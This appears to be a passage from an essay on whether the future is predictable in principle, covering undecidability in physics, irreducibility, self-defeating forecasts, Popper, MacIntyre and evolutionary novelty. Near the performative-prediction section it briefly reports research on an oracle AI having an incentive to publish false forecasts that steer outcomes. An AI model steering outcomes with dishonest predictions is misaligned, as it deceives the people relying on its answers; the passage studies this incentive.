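He then describes how to do this with a single moving particle. It flies upward at constant speed through a flat surface, and the point where it crosses gives its location in the square. Pairs of parabolic mirrors stretch or squeeze the pattern of paths, and further reflections return the particle to the surface from below. A finite number of mirrors is enough. No algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether the particle will ever cross region A, even if the starting coordinates are rational and the forecaster knows them exactly.

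Exact data would be enough to predict the pond, but not Moore's particle. The forecaster also cannot rely on long-run odds for the particle, as she can for the pond. Moore argues that nobody can compute long-term averages for a system like his, or even decide in general whether it is chaotic. In one of his simulations, neighboring paths separated more slowly than exponentially, so the behavior was not chaotic in the usual sense. He concedes that the systems are "somewhat contrived", but he thinks that three bodies moving under gravity might be just as complex.

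### Crystals and steady flows

Later researchers found undecidable questions in models that physicists already used. One concerns the spectral gap, the difference between the lowest energy a material can have and the next lowest. In a gapped material, this difference stays above a fixed amount, however large the sample. In a gapless one, the lowest energies get closer together as the sample grows, and the gaps between them shrink to zero. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues report that Cubitt and others proved in 2015 that no algorithm can determine, for every two-dimensional model material, whether it is gapped or gapless, even given a complete description of the forces between neighboring particles. In 2020 Johannes Bausch and colleagues extended the result to chains of particles.

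In the proof, the forces are chosen so that the material's lowest-energy state encodes a record of a universal computer running. The energy of this state depends very slightly on whether the computation halts. Many copies of the computation fit in the material, and together they amplify the difference enough to open or close the gap. In the chain version, the material is gapless if the computer halts and gapped if it runs forever.

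In 2021 Cardona and colleagues found a further example in fluids, a steady frictionless flow on a three-dimensional sphere that can simulate any Turing machine. The flow never changes, yet no algorithm can decide for every starting point whether a speck of dust will drift into a given region. This result is separate from Lorenz's argument, because the flow is not turbulent and the forecaster makes no error.

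These flows also differ greatly from those in any river or atmosphere. According to *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024), the versions in ordinary flat space have infinite energy and are therefore non-physical. Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues found the first such steady flows in a viscous fluid, but only in certain curved spaces whose geometry they had deformed, generally by a large amount (*Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, 2025). *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) states that "Turing-complete" in this work differs in important ways from the formal sense of emulating a universal machine.

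### Questions with a deadline

All these questions involve something unlimited, such as endless time or an infinite crystal, but forecasters usually face a deadline. To find out whether Moore's particle will enter region A within its first million crossings, a forecaster can calculate those crossings and check. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, agree that simulating a system over a bounded time is usually possible, even when its long-term behavior is not computable.

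The known exceptions are rather special. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave equation can have a solution that no algorithm can compute, even when the starting data are computable. *Goedel and Physics* attributes such cases to starting data that are not smooth enough.

The halting problem is also one-sided. If the particle enters region A, it does so at a particular crossing, and a long enough simulation will reach that crossing, although the forecaster may not know in advance how long to run it. But she has no general way to establish that the particle will never enter. Undecidability therefore limits her ability to rule events out. It gives no example of an event that happened and that a complete simulation would have missed.

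### Computational irreducibility

A simulation is only useful as a forecast if it finishes before the event. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) accepted that one can always calculate a physical system's behavior by simulating each step, but claimed that for many systems no method is faster. He called these systems computationally irreducible.

Chaotic systems need not be irreducible. The density of the pond in week n is sin²(2ⁿθ), so the forecaster can calculate it without working through the weeks in between. If θ is 1/1001 of half a turn, she can find the density in week one million with about twenty squarings, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1001 each time. An irreducible system would have no such shortcut, but she could still forecast it with a computer that goes through the steps faster than the system does.

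Researchers often treat irreducibility and undecidability as the same thing. Moore wrote that the best one can do with his particle is to simulate it and see, and he equated this with Wolfram's idea of irreducibility. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* adopts a weak definition that makes the two equivalent and uses the words interchangeably. But the evidence for them is very different, even for a single system. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbors. A proof published in 2004 showed that Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so some questions about its endless future are undecidable. However, *Explaining Emergence* (2023) says that no one has yet rigorously proved that it is irreducible.

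That judgment relies on a formal definition in Zwirn and Delahaye's *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011). Roughly, a system is irreducible if nobody can compute its nth state without passing through results close to those of every earlier step. They prove that no computation of such a system's nth state is faster than simulating the system. Showing that a particular system meets the definition is a separate task. Irreducibility may also depend on how one represents the problem, a possibility that *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) takes from earlier work.

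More recently, in *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, Wolfram proved what he describes as restricted forms of irreducibility by running all 4,096 Turing machines with two internal states and two symbols. For some functions, even the fastest of these machines takes time that grows at least with the square of the input's length. A larger machine might be faster, because it could store some answers in a lookup table. He also found a machine that takes exponentially long to return its input unchanged, which another machine does in one step. A long and intricate process is therefore poor evidence that no shortcut exists.

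There may be a shortcut to predicting a system's approximate state even when there is none for its exact state. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped the cells of cellular automata into blocks and found that the large-scale behavior was sometimes predictable, even when the original system had undecidable properties.

### Finite machines

Turing's machines have endless tapes, but real computers have limited memory. A deterministic machine with N bits of memory has only 2ᴺ possible states. If it receives no new input, it must repeat the same cycle forever once it returns to an earlier state, so within 2ᴺ steps it either stops or enters a loop. The halting problem is therefore decidable for such machines, because a forecaster can run one for 2ᴺ steps and see whether it has stopped.

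But the number of states quickly gets out of hand. Three hundred bits, enough to store about 38 characters of text, give

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

states. At a billion billion steps per second, running through them all would take about 5 × 10⁵⁴ times the present age of the universe. Many programs settle down long before that, or have a structure that lets someone prove what they will do. The exhaustive method is the one that is guaranteed to work, and nobody could carry it out.

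Physical models of finite size can also be hard to extrapolate. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues describe model materials, discovered by Bausch and others in 2018, whose properties stay the same up to some threshold size and then change completely. The threshold can be as large as the designer likes. An experimenter who tested larger and larger samples below the threshold would get consistent results, but extrapolating from them would give the wrong properties for a sample above it.

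### Noise

Moore's particle can imitate a computer with an infinite tape only because its position stores infinitely many digits. If a random disturbance shifted the particle by up to a millionth of the square's width at each crossing, the digits past roughly the twentieth binary place of each coordinate would become meaningless, leaving a tape of about 40 cells.

Braverman and colleagues studied systems that follow a computable law and whose states fill a bounded region of finitely many dimensions. They proved that if a small random shift is added at every step, then for almost every noise level an algorithm can compute the system's possible long-run statistics, such as how often it will be in a given region. Without noise, no algorithm can compute any of these statistics for some systems. Noise makes these statistics computable even though it makes a system's individual path harder to predict.

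They conjecture that no uncomputable behavior persists under noise in finite-dimensional systems. Their counterexample in infinitely many dimensions is an ordinary computer with unlimited storage, which tolerates small disturbances and can add memory as needed. No theorem covers every physical model, and Perales-Eceiza and colleagues list the effect of natural noise and temperature as an open problem.

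The spectral gap result for chains is fragile in another way. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) added a tiny, fixed, nonrandom term to the forces. In the original design, markers divide the chain into segments, each of which runs a copy of the computation. The energy bonus for placing markers shrinks extremely fast as the segments get longer. Beyond a certain length, even a tiny penalty on each marker outweighs that bonus and disables the amplification. The forecaster then has only a finite number of chain lengths to check, so the question becomes decidable. This result applies to one carefully chosen change to one family of models and does not establish what other disturbances would do.

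### What "in principle" means here

David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the limits these results place on people are "inviolable". This is true of the mathematics, because no amount of data or computing power can produce Turing's checker H. But Perales-Eceiza and colleagues regard undecidability as a feature of the mathematical model. Someone who measures the real system gets a definite result.

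The theorems are also weaker than they first sound. They show that every forecasting program gives a wrong answer or no answer in some case, but that case can differ from one program to another. No single yes-or-no question defeats every program, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, although we may be unable to tell which.

On this view, "unforeseeable in principle" therefore has a precise but narrow meaning. For any algorithm that never gives a wrong answer, there are starting points from which Moore's idealized particle never enters region A, but the algorithm can never establish this. These cases are structurally unpredictable for a predictor that relies on that algorithm. This argument does not cover real devices with limited memory or forecasts with a deadline, however impractical the calculation.

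In all these physical examples, the forecaster is outside the system, and her forecast has no effect on it. The program D in Turing's proof, by contrast, uses the forecast about itself to do the opposite of what is forecast.

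## The view that future knowledge and reactions to forecasts defeat prediction

Turing's program D has a physical counterpart that is easy to build, which philosophers call a counterpredictive device. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes one as a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a forecast of which light will flash, it flashes the other one. Nothing in the box is random, yet nobody can give it a correct forecast of what it will do next.

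People who read forecasts can react as the box does. Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre gave a different reason to doubt that anyone can foresee human affairs. History depends on discoveries, they argued, and a forecaster who could describe a discovery would already have made it. Both arguments depend on the forecaster being part of the world she is forecasting, so if they are sound, they hold even in a deterministic world.

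### The box and the demon

In the 1960s the brain researcher Donald MacKay and the philosopher Michael Scriven used cases like the box to argue about free will. MacKay held that a person is not bound to believe a forecast of her choice before she makes it, even one derived from a complete description of her brain, because believing it would change the brain it describes. Scriven thought he had found an essential unpredictability in human behavior. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reduces the puzzle to a line of algebra.

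A forecaster must print a digit, P, either 0 or 1, at a set time. Someone reads it and later chooses a digit, A, also 0 or 1. The forecast is correct if P = A. But this reader always chooses the digit that wasn't printed, so A = not-P. A correct forecast would therefore require P = not-P, which is impossible for either digit.

More data would not help the forecaster. Some earlier writers treated the puzzle as a race between her and the reader. She works out how he will react, then how he will react to her revised forecast, and so on, and she wins if she calculates faster than he does. Rummens and Cuypers remove the race by fixing the time of the forecast and leaving the reader enough time to respond.

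The laws still determine what happens. Suppose the forecaster is a computer instructed to print 0 whenever it finds no solution. It prints 0, and the reader chooses 1. An observer outside the universe could correctly forecast the 1 from the laws and the starting state. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. The laws and the starting state already fix both the computer's forecast, P, and the reader's choice, A. The outside observer only has to set her own forecast equal to A, but the forecaster inside needs P to equal A, which is an additional condition. That condition is sometimes met. If the reader is a fatalist who does whatever the forecast says, every forecast comes true. An astronomer can also forecast where Jupiter will be, because her calculations have no noticeable effect on its orbit.

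Scriven was therefore wrong to conclude that the available information could not imply a correct forecast, since the outside observer derives one from the same information. Rummens and Cuypers object that MacKay counted a forecast as true only if it would stay true whether or not the person heard and believed it. By that standard, no statement about a future human action is either true or false.

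The computer in the example can also compute that it will print 0 and that the reader will then choose 1. It could store this correct prediction in a file that the reader never opens, but it can't deliver it to the reader. The choice is impossible to infer, and so structurally unpredictable for this predictor, only if the reader can see or simulate everything the predictor concludes. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) claims that the paradox has "absolutely no implication" for the predictability of deterministic systems. That is true for outside observers and for predictors inside the system that can hide their conclusions from the reader, but not for inside predictors that can't.

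Ismael asks why anyone expected determinism to allow a demon inside the world. In Newtonian physics, no list of past events is enough to fix what happens next, because a body missing from the list could always interfere. The forecaster also has to know that the list is complete, and she could collect facts forever without learning that. Under relativity, to be certain at noon on Monday what the box will do at noon on Tuesday, she needs to know about everything within 24 light-hours, or about 26 billion kilometres, but information about what is happening there now has not reached her yet. The physics is sound, but it hardly matters for a box on a table, since nobody expects a disturbance from beyond Neptune to affect which light comes on. Ismael's other point matters more in practice. Any calculation of the flash from past events has to include the forecast itself, so the forecaster must first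 predict what she will predict.

### Wolpert's demon theorems

Ismael also gives a version with only one machine. Someone asks an oracle with a display screen whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "no", the correct answer was "yes", and if it displays "yes", the correct answer was "no".

David Wolpert built a general theory from questions of this type. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert 2007) argues that the limits arise because anyone who predicts, observes or remembers is part of the universe she asks about. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert 2017) gives a simpler version. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. In each history u, a forecaster has a setup X(u), which includes the question she is considering and the state of her instruments, and she reaches a yes-or-no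 conclusion Y(u). She can infer a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ could take, there is a setup under which she concludes "yes" exactly when Γ = γ. This standard is lenient because it counts answers that are right by accident.

Even so, for every forecaster there is a quantity that she cannot infer. If Γ is her own conclusion Y and she is asked whether it is "no", she would have to conclude "yes" exactly when she concludes "no". Wolpert also describes a physical version, in which Laplace is asked at ten o'clock whether the universe at noon will be outside a certain set of states. The set contains every noon state that follows from a history in which he is thinking "yes" at eleven. Whichever answer he gives at eleven, he will be wrong. A second demon might answer the question that defeats the first, and an overseer could pass each question to the right demon, but the whole team then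 counts as one forecaster, with an unanswerable question of its own.

Wolpert's second theorem concerns two forecasters, Bob and Alice, each of whom can consider any question regardless of what the other is considering. Bob must say whether Alice is thinking "yes", and Alice must say whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". If Bob thinks "yes" and is right, Alice is also thinking "yes", so she is wrong about Bob. If Bob thinks "no" and is right, Alice is also thinking "no", which means she is saying that Bob is thinking "yes", and she is wrong again. One of them is therefore always wrong. In any group of such forecasters, at most one can infer the conclusions of all the others.

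These theorems hold in a finite universe without chaos, and even for machines that could solve the halting problem. They also hold if the forecaster answers after the event, or if someone has loaded the correct future value into her computer. They are therefore very general, but less relevant to forecasting. If she can't answer a question even afterwards, the difficulty comes from how the question refers to her answer and has little to do with the future. Wolpert claims only that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense". The first theorem guarantees that each forecaster has one question she can't reliably answer, but another forecaster may be able to answer it, and the proof doesn't show that a question about next year's harvest is of this kind.

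### The fixed-point reply

Economists worried about systems that react to forecasts long before philosophers began to discuss the example of a box with lights. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). Herbert Simon replied in 1954, in work on election polls, that a forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) made the same argument about prices.

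Suppose that a newspaper publishes the probability p that a concert will sell out, and that a high number attracts buyers. The true probability is then 0.2 + 0.5p. If the paper publishes 0.8, the true probability becomes 0.6, and the forecast is wrong. To find a forecast that comes true, set

p = 0.2 + 0.5p

which gives p = 0.4. If the paper publishes 0.4, the probability is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. An editor who doesn't know the formula can still find this number over many similar concerts. She publishes 0.8, sees that 60% of them sell out, publishes 0.6, sees 50%, publishes 0.5, and so on. Each round halves the distance to 0.4. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a similar theorem about machine-learning models that change the data on which their makers retrain them. Under certain technical conditions, the retraining settles down if the model's influence is weak enough.

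The argument works for any continuous reaction. Let R(p) be the probability of the event after the paper publishes p. Since R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, the difference R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If R is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some p, and publishing that p gives a correct forecast. This holds even if people react against the forecast. For example, if a high number puts buyers off, so that the probability is 0.9 − 0.8p, the correct forecast is 0.5. But if the probability is 0.9 when the published figure is below 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise, the difference jumps from positive to negative without reaching zero, so no published figure is correct.

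| Published forecast | Followers: 0.2 + 0.5p | Gradual contrarians: 0.9 − 0.8p | Contrarians with a jump at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | **0.40** | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | **0.50** | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The red-and-green box belongs in the last column. A crowd usually responds more smoothly to a forecast, even if each member has a sharp threshold. In a town of 10,000 voters who all change their minds at different poll numbers, each switch moves the result by a hundredth of a percentage point, so some published poll will be right to within about one vote. The crowd's response can still jump if many people share a threshold. For example, a bank's depositors might all decide to withdraw their money once the published risk of failure reaches 50%.

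Randomizing lets the forecaster get around even a jump, in a limited sense. With the rule in the last column, she can toss a coin and publish either slightly less or slightly more than 0.5. The concert sells out 90% of the time after the lower number and 10% of the time after the higher one, so on average it sells out half the time, as forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can efficiently learn random forecasts that are calibrated in this sense, however abruptly people react. But he also shows that a calibrated forecast may explain none of the variation in what happens. For example, if an event's probability always equals the published number, a forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but no more informative than a coin toss, although a forecast of 0 or 1 would have been right every time.

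The fixed point may also be hard to find, or may not exist. If only half of the concertgoers believe the newspaper, the rule might be 0.2 + 0.25p, and the correct forecast falls from 0.40 to about 0.27. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's model has a different correct forecast for every level of belief, so a correct forecast could exist without any forecaster finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

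A forecaster who knows the correct number may still have a reason to publish a different one. Suppose she publishes a probability p that a concert will sell out, and her penalty is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the concert sells out and 0 if it doesn't. This is a standard way to reward honest probabilities. If the chance of a sellout is 0.2 + 0.5p, her expected penalty is 0.2 + 0.1p. The true forecast of 0.4 gives an expected penalty of 0.24, while the false forecast of 0 gives only 0.20, because it keeps buyers away and makes the outcome easier to guess. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this kind of influence steering. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* analyzes the same incentive for an oracle AI, a system that answers questions and whose answers affect what happens.

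### Popper on future knowledge

Popper's argument is about what forecasters can know, whether or not anyone reacts to their forecasts. He directed it against thinkers, including Marxists, who believed that laws of history would let them predict where society was heading. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasons roughly as follows.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
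2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Few people would dispute Popper's first premise, that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, after antibiotics and nuclear weapons. But this premise isn't enough to support his conclusion, because a strong influence on history can still leave many outcomes unaffected. A demographer can estimate how many 70-year-olds a country will have in twenty years without knowing which drugs chemists will discover. Popper accepted this. He limited his conclusion to developments that new knowledge may affect, and he allowed that economists can predict what would happen under stated conditions.

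The second premise fails to distinguish between forecasting what a discovery will be and forecasting whether and when somebody will make it. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to have the sequence within fifteen years, and it took thirteen. They could make this forecast without knowing the sequence because they understood roughly how to get it. People who predict when AI will reach a certain level of ability are making the same type of forecast, often without an agreed method to go on. Even the content of a discovery is sometimes partly foreseeable. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev described an undiscovered element with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 6. Four years later a French chemist found gallium, whose values are 69.7 and 5.9.

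Popper supported the premise by claiming that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He had defended a version of this claim at length in 1950. Rummens and Cuypers find his arguments interesting but not fully convincing, and think Popper seems to have agreed. One argument is that a computer can't answer a certain mathematical question about its own consistency, and so supposedly can't predict whether it will answer it. They reply that one could build a computer that responds to every mathematical question with an error message, which would be very easy to predict.

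Popper's short version, that we cannot know today what we shall know only tomorrow, is much harder to fault because it is true by definition. Any result obtained today would be part of today's knowledge. For the same reason, we can't use it to determine which discoveries have to wait. A quicker researcher or a larger computer might make tomorrow's discovery today.

The argument that future knowledge can't be predicted doesn't apply to someone who already has that knowledge. A geometry teacher can predict what her pupils will find out in the next lesson. Popper anticipated this objection by extending his claim to whole societies of predictors. A group that includes the teacher can't state in advance a theorem that none of its members knows. This part of the argument holds, and it limits a community's forecasts of its own discoveries.

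### MacIntyre's wheel

MacIntyre developed Popper's idea in *After Virtue* (1981), as part of an attack on social scientists and managers who claimed law-like knowledge of society. He imagines a conversation in the Old Stone Age. One speaker predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realizes that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody is going to invent it later.

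The argument has three steps. Someone who predicts an invention must say what it is. To describe something radically new, they must already have the concept of it. Anyone who has the concept has already invented the thing.

The first step overlooks that an invention can be described by its purpose. Someone who had never thought of a wheel could predict that people would find a way for two men to move a stone that now takes ten. The second step is the most secure, because nobody can recite next year's best poem, or write out a proof that will first appear in 2050, without already having the poem or the proof. The third step is true of only some inventions. Anyone who can describe a wheel can more or less make one, but H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and physicists and engineers did not build them until 1945.

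Like the forecaster facing the box, the Stone Age prophet in MacIntyre's example goes wrong partly because he announces his prediction. If he had kept quiet, someone in the next valley might have invented the wheel independently six years later, as he had foreseen. His own early insight would still spoil a forecast about who will be first, but not one about what other people will do. Some of the example's force comes from the announcement, even though MacIntyre presents it as a point about concepts.

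MacIntyre names three other sources of unpredictability. One is that a person who hasn't made up her mind can't predict her own decision. He admits that others may be able to predict it, but they can't predict their own undecided actions, some of which will affect her. Ismael compares asking someone what she will decide to asking an oracle what answer it is about to display, because any answer it gives will be correct. She can't forecast her decision because she hasn't made it yet, but a friend who knows her well and doesn't get involved may still be able to.

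The next source of unpredictability is strategy, because rivals try to predict one another while staying unpredictable themselves. In the simplest games, an observer can't predict the winner but can still give the exact odds. For example, if two players each show heads or tails, and one wins when the coins match, each does best to choose at random with equal odds, so each has a 50% chance of winning. MacIntyre adds that real conflicts rarely have a settled list of players and moves. This is a more serious problem, since there is then no definite set of outcomes to assign probabilities to.

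MacIntyre's last source of unpredictability is pure accident. He repeats the story that Napoleon had a cold at Waterloo and left much of the command to Marshal Ney, who had four horses shot from under him that day. But colds and bullets have causes, so a defender of the missing-information view can say that in all such cases we merely lacked the relevant facts. MacIntyre also thought that timetables, statistical regularities and natural causes make much of human life predictable, that people can often explain afterwards what they could not have foreseen, and that all this is compatible with determinism.

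### Forecasters who stay silent

The first argument and most of the second do not apply to an outside observer who tells nobody what she expects. It is unclear, however, whether any actual forecaster of human affairs is in that position. An investor who foresees a crash and sells her shares gives the market information even if she tells nobody. A health ministry that forecasts an epidemic hopes people will react, so keeping the forecast secret would protect its accuracy but defeat its purpose.

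Publishing a conditional forecast is often a better solution. Any forecast that tells the box which light it will flash will be wrong. But a forecaster can correctly tell it that it will flash red if it reads "green" and green if it reads "red", and the box's reaction will confirm this. Similarly, the ministry can publish one estimate for a population that stays at home and another for a population that doesn't. The forecaster can also rule out anything the reader is unable to do, such as flashing blue if it has no blue light.

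However much data and computing power an insider has, there are still three things she can't do. She can't reliably answer a question that Wolpert's method constructs from her own answer. She can't correctly forecast the choice of someone who learns everything she concludes and is both able and determined to do the opposite. And she can't describe a discovery in full before anyone, herself included, has made it. Conditional forecasts help with the second problem, as long as she can list the reactions they have to cover. The box has two possible reactions, so she can list them, but in MacIntyre's conflicts without settled players or moves, she may not know which reactions to include.

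## The view that the possibilities themselves cannot be listed in advance

A forecaster facing the red-and-green box can publish one forecast for each of its two reactions. A forecaster of the evolution of life would have no complete list of possibilities to work from, according to Stuart Kauffman and the mathematicians Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil. They argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) that organisms keep creating new kinds of possibility that nobody could have stated beforehand.

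The forecaster at least knew the possibilities for the photon at the beam splitter and for Moore's particle. Caves and Schack's measure of missing information also requires a list of possibilities, and Longo and colleagues conclude that nobody can calculate such a quantity for evolution.

### Physics lists the possibilities first

Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, explains the method of physics with seven balls on a billiard table. A physicist writes down the position and momentum of each ball, the edges of the table, and Newton's laws, and then calculates the paths. The table and the balls fix the state space, which is every possible combination of positions and momenta, before she calculates anything. The laws and the starting state then entail one path through this space, as the premises of a syllogism entail its conclusion. Chaos makes the path hard to predict but adds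 no states to the space. Quantum mechanics may leave the result of a single measurement open, but it still fixes the set of possible results.

Physicists sometimes work without knowing how big the state space is. Each particle in a box needs three numbers for its position and three for its momentum, so n particles need 6n, and a chemical reaction can change n. Longo and colleagues reply that the new particles are of known kinds, so n is just one more quantity to track. In quantum field theory, particles can appear spontaneously, but a new electron has the same properties as every other electron.

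They argue that biology differs because its relevant variables include functions. A heart pumps blood, makes sounds, and shakes the fluid around it. All three are physical effects, but only pumping is the heart's function, because it helps keep the animal alive. A part can therefore acquire a new function without changing physically, if one of its other effects starts to help the organism survive.

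### From a screwdriver to no law

Kauffman asks readers to name all the uses of a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a can of paint or wedge a door. Someone could tie it to a stick to spear fish, and rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. He thinks the number of uses is indefinite and that, unlike the whole numbers, the uses have no natural order. He infers that no algorithm can list them all or reliably search for a new one.

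Kauffman then applies this to the molecules in a bacterium. A protein has many physical effects, most of which make no difference to the cell. In a new environment, one of these effects may help the cell survive, and if the cell's descendants inherit the effect, they will tend to spread. Selection acts on the whole cell, and biologists can tell which effect of which protein mattered only after selection has occurred. A biologist describing the lineage now needs a variable for the new function, which, on his account, she could not have included in her equations earlier.

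An equation of motion describes how a set of variables changes, so a physicist can't write one without knowing the variables. She would also need boundary conditions, like the edges of a billiard table. For an organism, these are its niche, the features of its surroundings on which its way of life depends, but which features those are depends on the organism. Longo and colleagues compare this with a river that shapes the banks that guide it. A physicist can try to solve for the water and the banks together because she knows which quantities to put in the equations, but nobody knows beforehand which quantities belong in the equations for a niche. Longo and colleagues conclude that no law entails the evolution of the biosphere.

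Defenders of this view also argue that no one can assign probabilities to what evolution will produce. Probabilities are only defined over a sample space, a set of possible outcomes stated beforehand. Betting on dice is rational because a die has six faces and a gambler can work out the odds, but on this view evolution has no sample space. Whether a forecaster can still give a sensible probability to "something else" is a separate question. Defenders accept that physics can explain how an existing heart works, and deny only that anyone could have deduced hearts in advance.

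### The swim bladder

Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, an organ that helps most fish stay at a given depth. Some early bony fish had lungs that supplemented their gills. Air in the lungs also made the fish more buoyant, but at first this was a side effect. In their account, water got into some lungs, leaving a sac that held both air and water. This sac could evolve into a swim bladder, in which the ratio of air to water keeps the fish from rising or sinking. Biologists call such a change of use a preadaptation or exaptation. Two other examples are the jaw bones that became the bones of the mammalian middle ear, and the proteins that came together to form the flagellum, the rotating tail with which some bacteria swim.

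Before the swim bladder evolved, an observer could have imagined one without thereby making it, so MacIntyre's argument about the wheel doesn't show that she couldn't have listed it among the possibilities. She could also have worked out the physics from a fish with lungs. If a fish's flesh is 7% denser than fresh water, gas amounting to about 6.5% of its total volume will balance it exactly. But she might have had no reason to single out buoyancy from countless other side effects. Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* accordingly calls evolution "partially lawless", meaning that the swim bladder has a causal explanation, but we can give it only in retrospect.

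Kauffman and his colleagues ask more broadly whether anyone could name every preadaptation that might arise in humans over the next three million years. They answer no, because nobody could list all the environments in which selection might act, or know that the list was complete.

The adjacent possible consists of the new forms that can arise from what already exists. Once fish had lungs, the swim bladder was in the adjacent possible, and once they had swim bladders, so was a worm or bacterium that lived only inside them. *Biocosmology* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) describes the adjacent possible as the states that differ from the present one by a few alterations. It shrinks when selection removes variants and grows when new niches appear.

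Selection may have favored the swim bladder because it controlled buoyancy. It did not favor the organ as a home for worms, but the organ made it possible for worms to live there. Longo and colleagues call this relation enablement and distinguish it from causation. The edge of a billiard table causes a ball to bounce back, but a swim bladder does not cause a worm to evolve. They make the same distinction in medicine, where a bacterium causes pneumonia and a weak lung or poor immune system enables it.

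### Proteins that will never exist

The same paper adds an argument from sheer numbers. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, so the number of possible proteins 200 amino acids long is

20²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶⁰

Suppose that each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe had made a different protein every Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds) since the Big Bang. They would have made about 10¹⁴¹ proteins by now, and would need about 10¹¹⁹ times the present age of the universe to make all the possible proteins. (The paper gives 10³⁹ times, which is roughly the result if every *pair* of particles makes a protein each Planck time.) On either figure, nearly all possible proteins will never exist. In this sense the universe is non-ergodic, meaning that it does not visit all its possible states. Which proteins it contains depends on its history.

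But this argument is about making proteins, and has little to do with listing them. Anyone can specify the whole set in one line, as every sequence of 200 amino acids drawn from 20 types. Similarly, players will never play most possible chess games, but chess still has a fixed set of positions. Longo and colleagues concede the general point when they discuss glass. As glass cools, it settles into one of many arrangements without passing through the others, and physicists still describe all of them in one stable state space. The argument that possibilities cannot be listed in advance therefore has to rest on functions.

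### New goods from old ones

Scientific American makes the same case about the economy. New products often use features of old ones that nobody had thought important, so a forecaster could list every combination of existing goods without knowing what each was for. A thousand goods, for example, make 499,500 pairs, which a computer could print in seconds.

The microwave oven is an example. Engineers developed powerful magnetrons, tubes that generate microwaves, for wartime radar. According to the usual story, the engineer Percy Spencer noticed in the 1940s that one had melted the chocolate in his pocket, and his company turned the tube into an oven. Cooking food had been a side effect, like the buoyancy of a fish's lung. According to Scientific American, we know that a coin toss will give heads or tails and how often to expect each, but innovations have no comparable set of outcomes on which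 to base statistics.

A forecaster in 1940 could have predicted that someone would find new ways to heat food, but she would have struggled to foresee that radar technology would lead to the microwave oven. The economic case that possibilities cannot be listed in advance is strongest for such details and weaker for the needs that inventions serve, many of which are old and easy to name.

### Replaying evolution in a flask

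Biologists have tested the related question of whether evolution would take the same course if it started again. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* refers to Stephen Jay Gould's image of replaying the tape of life. Gould thought that evolution would take a radically different path in any replay.

In 1988 Richard Lenski's laboratory founded twelve initially identical populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Their flasks contain a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. Every day the researchers move a sample from each flask into fresh medium. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that one population had evolved the ability to live on citrate by generation 31,500, after more than 30,000 generations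 in which none did.

The trait may have appeared late because it needed an extremely rare mutation, equally likely at any time, or because it needed an ordinary mutation that only worked after earlier changes in that population. The laboratory had frozen samples along the way, so Blount and his colleagues could restart evolution from different points in the population's history. Later starting points should produce the trait more often only if it depended on earlier changes. They found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10¹² cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 × 10¹² cells grown from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. Later clones produced them significantly more often. The team inferred that some preparatory change had arisen by about generation 20,000.

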